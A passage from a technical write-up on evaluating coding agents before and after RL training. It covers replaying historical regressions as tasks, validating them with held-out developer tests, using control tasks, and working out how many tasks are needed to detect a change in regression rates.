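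| Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* | 200 | The broken code | Yes | Repair the bug |

### From a bug fix to a task

The date-parser history shows how to build one task. Commit 1 added the function, commit 2 made the parser ignore clock times but broke parsing of "5 March 2026", and commit 5 fixed that regression.

1. **Find a fix with a test.** Commit 5 adds a test that calls `parse_date("5 March 2026")`.
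2. **Trace the cause.** SZZ, an agent or bisection points to commit 2.
3. **Confirm it by running the test.** The test must pass on commit 1, fail on commit 2, still fail on commit 4 and pass on commit 5.
4. **Describe the original task.** The description comes from the issue behind commit 2, which asked the parser to ignore clock times.
5. **Run the agent on commit 1.** The environment contains no later history and has no internet access, so the agent can't look up the fix.
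6. **Grade the patch in a clean copy.** The evaluator runs the tests of the original task, then the project's existing tests, then the held-out test from commit 5.

Step 3 follows RegMiner, a tool that mines Java projects for regressions. Song, Wu and colleagues also require the test to fail with the same error, at the same place, on both the commit that introduced the regression and the commit just before the fix. This helps rule out a test that fails on the older commit for an unrelated reason, such as a missing file.

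The check on the parent is worth doing. It excludes incomplete fixes, because a test for "2026-03-05 2:30 PM" would fail on commit 1. It also makes the test fairer, since a test that runs on the parent can't depend on a function name that the developer invented later. Finally, it checks SZZ's result directly. Patel and colleagues compared SZZ with 262 cases in which maintainers had named the PR at fault, and SZZ was wrong in 34% of them. Using two language models as judges reduced that to 8%, but the models still judged by reading rather than by running a test.

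With the parent check, an empty patch always passes the held-out test because it changes nothing, so the evaluator should count regressions only among patches that solve the original task. In Patel and colleagues' results, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 18.4% of the original tasks but passed 26.0% of the later tests on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.4% and passed 24.0%. Qwen probably got some of those passes by leaving working code alone. Running the later tests on the starting code would show how many of the 212 tasks are real regressions.

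In step 4, a description that says "keep only the text before the first space" forces the agent to reproduce the bug, and one that says "written-out months must still work" tells it which regression to avoid. Patel and colleagues had a language model check every description for both faults. They also dropped cases where maintainers had reversed a deliberate decision after complaints, because an agent couldn't have predicted the reversal.

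Few candidates pass all these checks. Patel and colleagues validated 492 of 11,609 pairs (4%), and Chen, Huang and colleagues kept 2% of their vulnerabilities. Shi, Zeng and colleagues validated 172 of 522 (33%), but they had started with fixes whose messages named the introducing commit and had screened them by hand. They lost the most candidates, 141, because the tests didn't fail on the supposed introducing commit. Model fees were about a dollar per accepted task, so the shortage of usable history is a bigger obstacle than the expense.

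### Tasks that people got wrong

Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that putting agents in the situations where developers introduced vulnerabilities allows a fair comparison with people. Both do get the same task, but the tasks include only cases where the developer failed, so the human failure rate is 100%. An agent that failed on 40% of these tasks would look much safer than people, even if it also broke many things that people get right.

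A fairer design would add control tasks from commits with no known regression, each matched to a replayed commit by project, date, kind of change and size. Controls have no later bug fix to supply a test, but developers keep adding tests for old behaviour. The evaluator can collect later tests that pass on both the control commit and its parent, and hold them out. The replayed tasks need such tests too, because a bug fix's test checks only for the original developer's mistake, and an agent may make a different one.

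Suppose that a share s of all the usable commits introduced a known regression, and that the agent's regression rate is r₁ on replayed tasks and r₀ on controls. Its estimated rate on ordinary work is

s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Suppose people introduced regressions in 5% of tasks (s), and the agent introduces them in 40% of those tasks (r₁) and 4% of the others (r₀). The agent's overall rate is 2% + 3.8% = 5.8%, slightly worse than people's 5%. If we had replayed only the tasks where people introduced regressions, the agent would have seemed less than half as risky as people. The comparison is still rough, since people's 5% includes only the regressions that someone has found.

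A comparison of one model before and after RL doesn't need a human baseline, because both versions attempt the same tasks. Controls still help, because the replayed tasks represent mistakes that people make, and an agent might learn new ones during training.

### Remembered fixes and unsuitable tests

If the model's training data included the later fix, the model may avoid the regression by recalling that fix. If it memorized the original commit instead, it may reproduce the developer's code, including the bug. Patel and colleagues argue that memorization can't be a serious problem in their benchmark because even the best model scored only 24.5%. This low score shows that the models weren't recalling most of the fixes, but some of the successes could still have come from memorization.

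The two versions in a before-and-after comparison share their earlier training, so much of this effect should cancel out. It won't if the RL tasks came from the same projects, so the evaluator should exclude those projects. The safest tasks are ones where both the introducing commit and the fix are newer than the model's training data. These take time to accumulate, because the median gap between paired PRs in Patel and colleagues' data was 88 days and the longest was more than three years. A benchmark of only recent tasks will also over-represent regressions that people notice quickly. Reporting old and new tasks separately would show whether either problem matters.

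The held-out test may also be too strict, for example if it checks for the old wording of an error message that the agent had good reason to change. Running the test on patches from several agents helps find such cases, but a high failure rate doesn't prove that a test is unfair. In one of Patel and colleagues' tasks, agents had to reorder some steps in a library that builds Python classes. Users often passed the library a generator, a source of values that can be read only once. After the reordering, the code read the generator twice and got nothing the second time. All eleven models failed the later test, although the developers fixed the problem with a single line.

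Reviewers have to read the failures and label each one a regression, a valid alternative or uncertain. They should see the task, the patch and the failing input, but not whether the agent wrote the patch before or after training.

A regression may appear far from the lines the agent edited. Ho and colleagues describe a Java library for running commands on remote machines, where a commit made one method escape percent signs. Another method, which the commit hadn't touched, still had callers escape them, so they were escaped twice. A reviewer who read only the patch would probably miss this. Ho and colleagues distinguish such remote regressions from local ones, where the edited code stops working, and from changes that expose an older bug. Reporting the three types separately would show whether RL had taught an agent to check only the code it edits.

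### Comparing checkpoints before and after RL

The evaluator then runs both versions of the model on every task with identical settings, including the prompt, which can strongly affect the results. When Patel and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to consider edge cases the task didn't mention, the share of tasks it solved without the later defect rose from 18.4% to 31.6%.

Each patch gets two regression results, one from visible tests and one from held-out tests. The visible tests are the project's existing ones, which the agent can run before it submits, and the held-out tests are the later ones. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues count a test as visible if its pass-or-fail result helps to select a patch, even if its code is hidden. The same should apply to checkpoints, so developers who use the held-out results to decide when to stop training need a fresh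 set of tests for the final measurement.

| Regressions on visible tests | Regressions on held-out tests | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall by a similar proportion | The agent has become more careful in general |
| Fall | No change | The agent has learned to fit the tests it can run |
| Fall | Rise | Damage has moved to behaviour that the visible tests don't cover |
| No change | Fall | The visible rate was already near zero, or the answers leaked |
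| Rise | Rise | The agent makes larger or riskier changes |
| No change | No change | Training had little effect, or the sample is too small to show one |

An agent can fit to the visible tests without gaming them. One that learns to run the existing tests and fix whatever fails will also produce the results in the second row. This helps its users, but they shouldn't expect the same improvement where tests are missing.

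The second row could also occur because later tests are harder to pass than the project's existing ones, since they cover behaviour that people overlooked. To check this, the evaluator can remove a random half of the existing tests before the agent starts and run them only at the end. Because the split is random, the two halves should be about equally hard. If regressions decrease in the half that the agent can run but stay level in the hidden half, difficulty can't be the reason.

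A statistically significant fall in regressions on visible tests and a non-significant one on held-out tests don't show that the second row applies. The regression rate might have fallen from 12% to 8% on visible tests and from 12% to 9% on held-out tests, but only the first fall would be statistically significant. The evaluator should subtract each task's change on held-out tests from its change on visible tests, and test whether the average difference is zero.

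None of these patterns shows which part of the training was responsible. That still takes separate training runs that differ only in that part.

### How many tasks

Suppose that the regression rate among patches that solve the task is p₁ before training and p₂ after it. With separate sets of tasks for the two versions, the number each needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

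The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, uses a similar approximation.

| Rate before RL | Rate after RL | Solved tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 3,830 |
| 12% | 8% | 880 |
| 12% | 6% | 350 |
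| 30% | 20% | 290 |

Telling 12% from 8% therefore takes about 880 solved tasks per version, or about 1,450 attempted tasks if the agent solves 60.7% of them. No benchmark in the earlier table is close to that size. A fall from 30% to 20%, in the last row, is the same proportional improvement but takes a third as many tasks to detect. Replaying past regressions is therefore good for detecting a change, but estimating how often regressions happen in ordinary work requires controls.

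**Pairing.** Giving both versions the same tasks removes much of the noise, because they often introduce regressions on the same ones. If ρ is the correlation between their results, the term in square brackets shrinks by 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). With ρ = 0.5, distinguishing a 12% regression rate from an 8% one takes about 450 tasks in total, compared with 1,760 split across two separate sets. The paired tasks must be ones that both versions solve.

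*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers chose. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36, according to the study's power analysis as reported in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

Let bᵢ and aᵢ again be the chances that an attempt at task i causes a regression before and after training. With k attempts per task by each version, the variance that determines the sample size is

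Var(aᵢ − bᵢ) + [mean of bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) + mean of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)] / k

More attempts shrink only the second part. The first part reflects real differences between tasks, and only more tasks can reduce its effect. If the first part is 0.012 and the square brackets come to 0.079, which fits the correlation of 0.5 above, the requirements for telling 12% from 8% are roughly these:

| Attempts per task by each version | Tasks | Attempts in total |
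|---|---|---|
| 1 | 446 | 892 |
| 4 | 156 | 1,248 |
| 10 | 98 | 1,960 |

Running four attempts per task takes more computing time than running one, but it cuts the number of tasks needed by almost two-thirds. This is usually worthwhile when 96% of candidate tasks fail validation. Evaluators should set the number of attempts in advance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results, which can make noise look like progress.

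Tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. With m tasks per project and a correlation of c between their outcomes, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. If 880 unrelated tasks would be enough, drawing them from 35 projects with a correlation of 0.05 would raise the requirement to about 1,940. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for both pairing and clustering by project. Evaluations often neglect these corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

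That paper also compares a model with itself as a safeguard. In this evaluation, the evaluator would run the pre-RL model twice and analyse the second set of results as if they came from the RL-trained model. If such comparisons find a "significant" change much more than 5% of the time, the analysis is wrong.

If flaky tests make 3% of held-out results fail for reasons unrelated to the patch, true rates of 12% and 8% appear as 14.6% and 10.8%. The gap barely changes, but the added noise raises the number of tasks an unpaired comparison needs from 880 to about 1,150. An evaluator can remove most flaky tests by running each test 20 times on both the parent and the fixed version, and discarding any that fails even once.

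It is also useful to run each test repeatedly on the agent's patch. If a test passed all 20 times on the parent commit but fails 6 of 20 times on the patch, the patch has probably introduced an intermittent fault. Rerunning a failed test until it passes would hide that regression.

### What to report

Wu, Feng and colleagues propose a profile of five things to record about any judgement that a patch is correct. The last column applies this profile to this evaluation.

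| Part of the profile | What it covers | What to record here |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Where each test came from, and who or what saw it or its results | The commit that added each held-out test, and confirmation that it affected no reward, patch or choice of checkpoint |
| Behavioural scope | Which behaviour the tests check | Separate results for replayed tasks, controls, visible tests and held-out tests |
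| Oracle basis and dependence | What determines the expected result, and whether the agent's work depends on the same source | The developers' later tests, their results on all four versions, and whether the fix is older than the model's training data |
| Execution integrity | What actually ran | Software versions, skipped tests, timeouts, and the rule for reruns |
| Label adjudication | How people settled what a failure means | Who reviewed the failures, what they could see, where they disagreed, and what they left uncertain |

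The profile keeps its parts separate rather than combining them into a score, so strength in one part doesn't make up for weakness in another. In particular, Wu, Feng and colleagues separate exposure during training from fitting to the tests. A model may have memorised the answer to a task even if the tests are excellent, and a new task can still have weak tests.

Their proposed minimum record also includes the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them, time and computing limits, the cost of checking, and the number of items left after each filter. For this evaluation, these counts should start with the candidate fixes and continue through the confirmed regressions, the tasks each version solved, and the tasks both solved. Without these counts, a reader can't tell whether a lower regression rate came from safer patches or from a different set of solved tasks.

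Uncertain cases need a separate count. Suppose 40 of 500 solved patches fail a held-out test, and reviewers label 22 of them regressions, 8 valid alternatives and 10 uncertain. The measured regression rate is then between 4.4% and 6.4%, depending on how many of the uncertain patches count as regressions. If the rate before training was 6%, the agent could appear to have improved or worsened.
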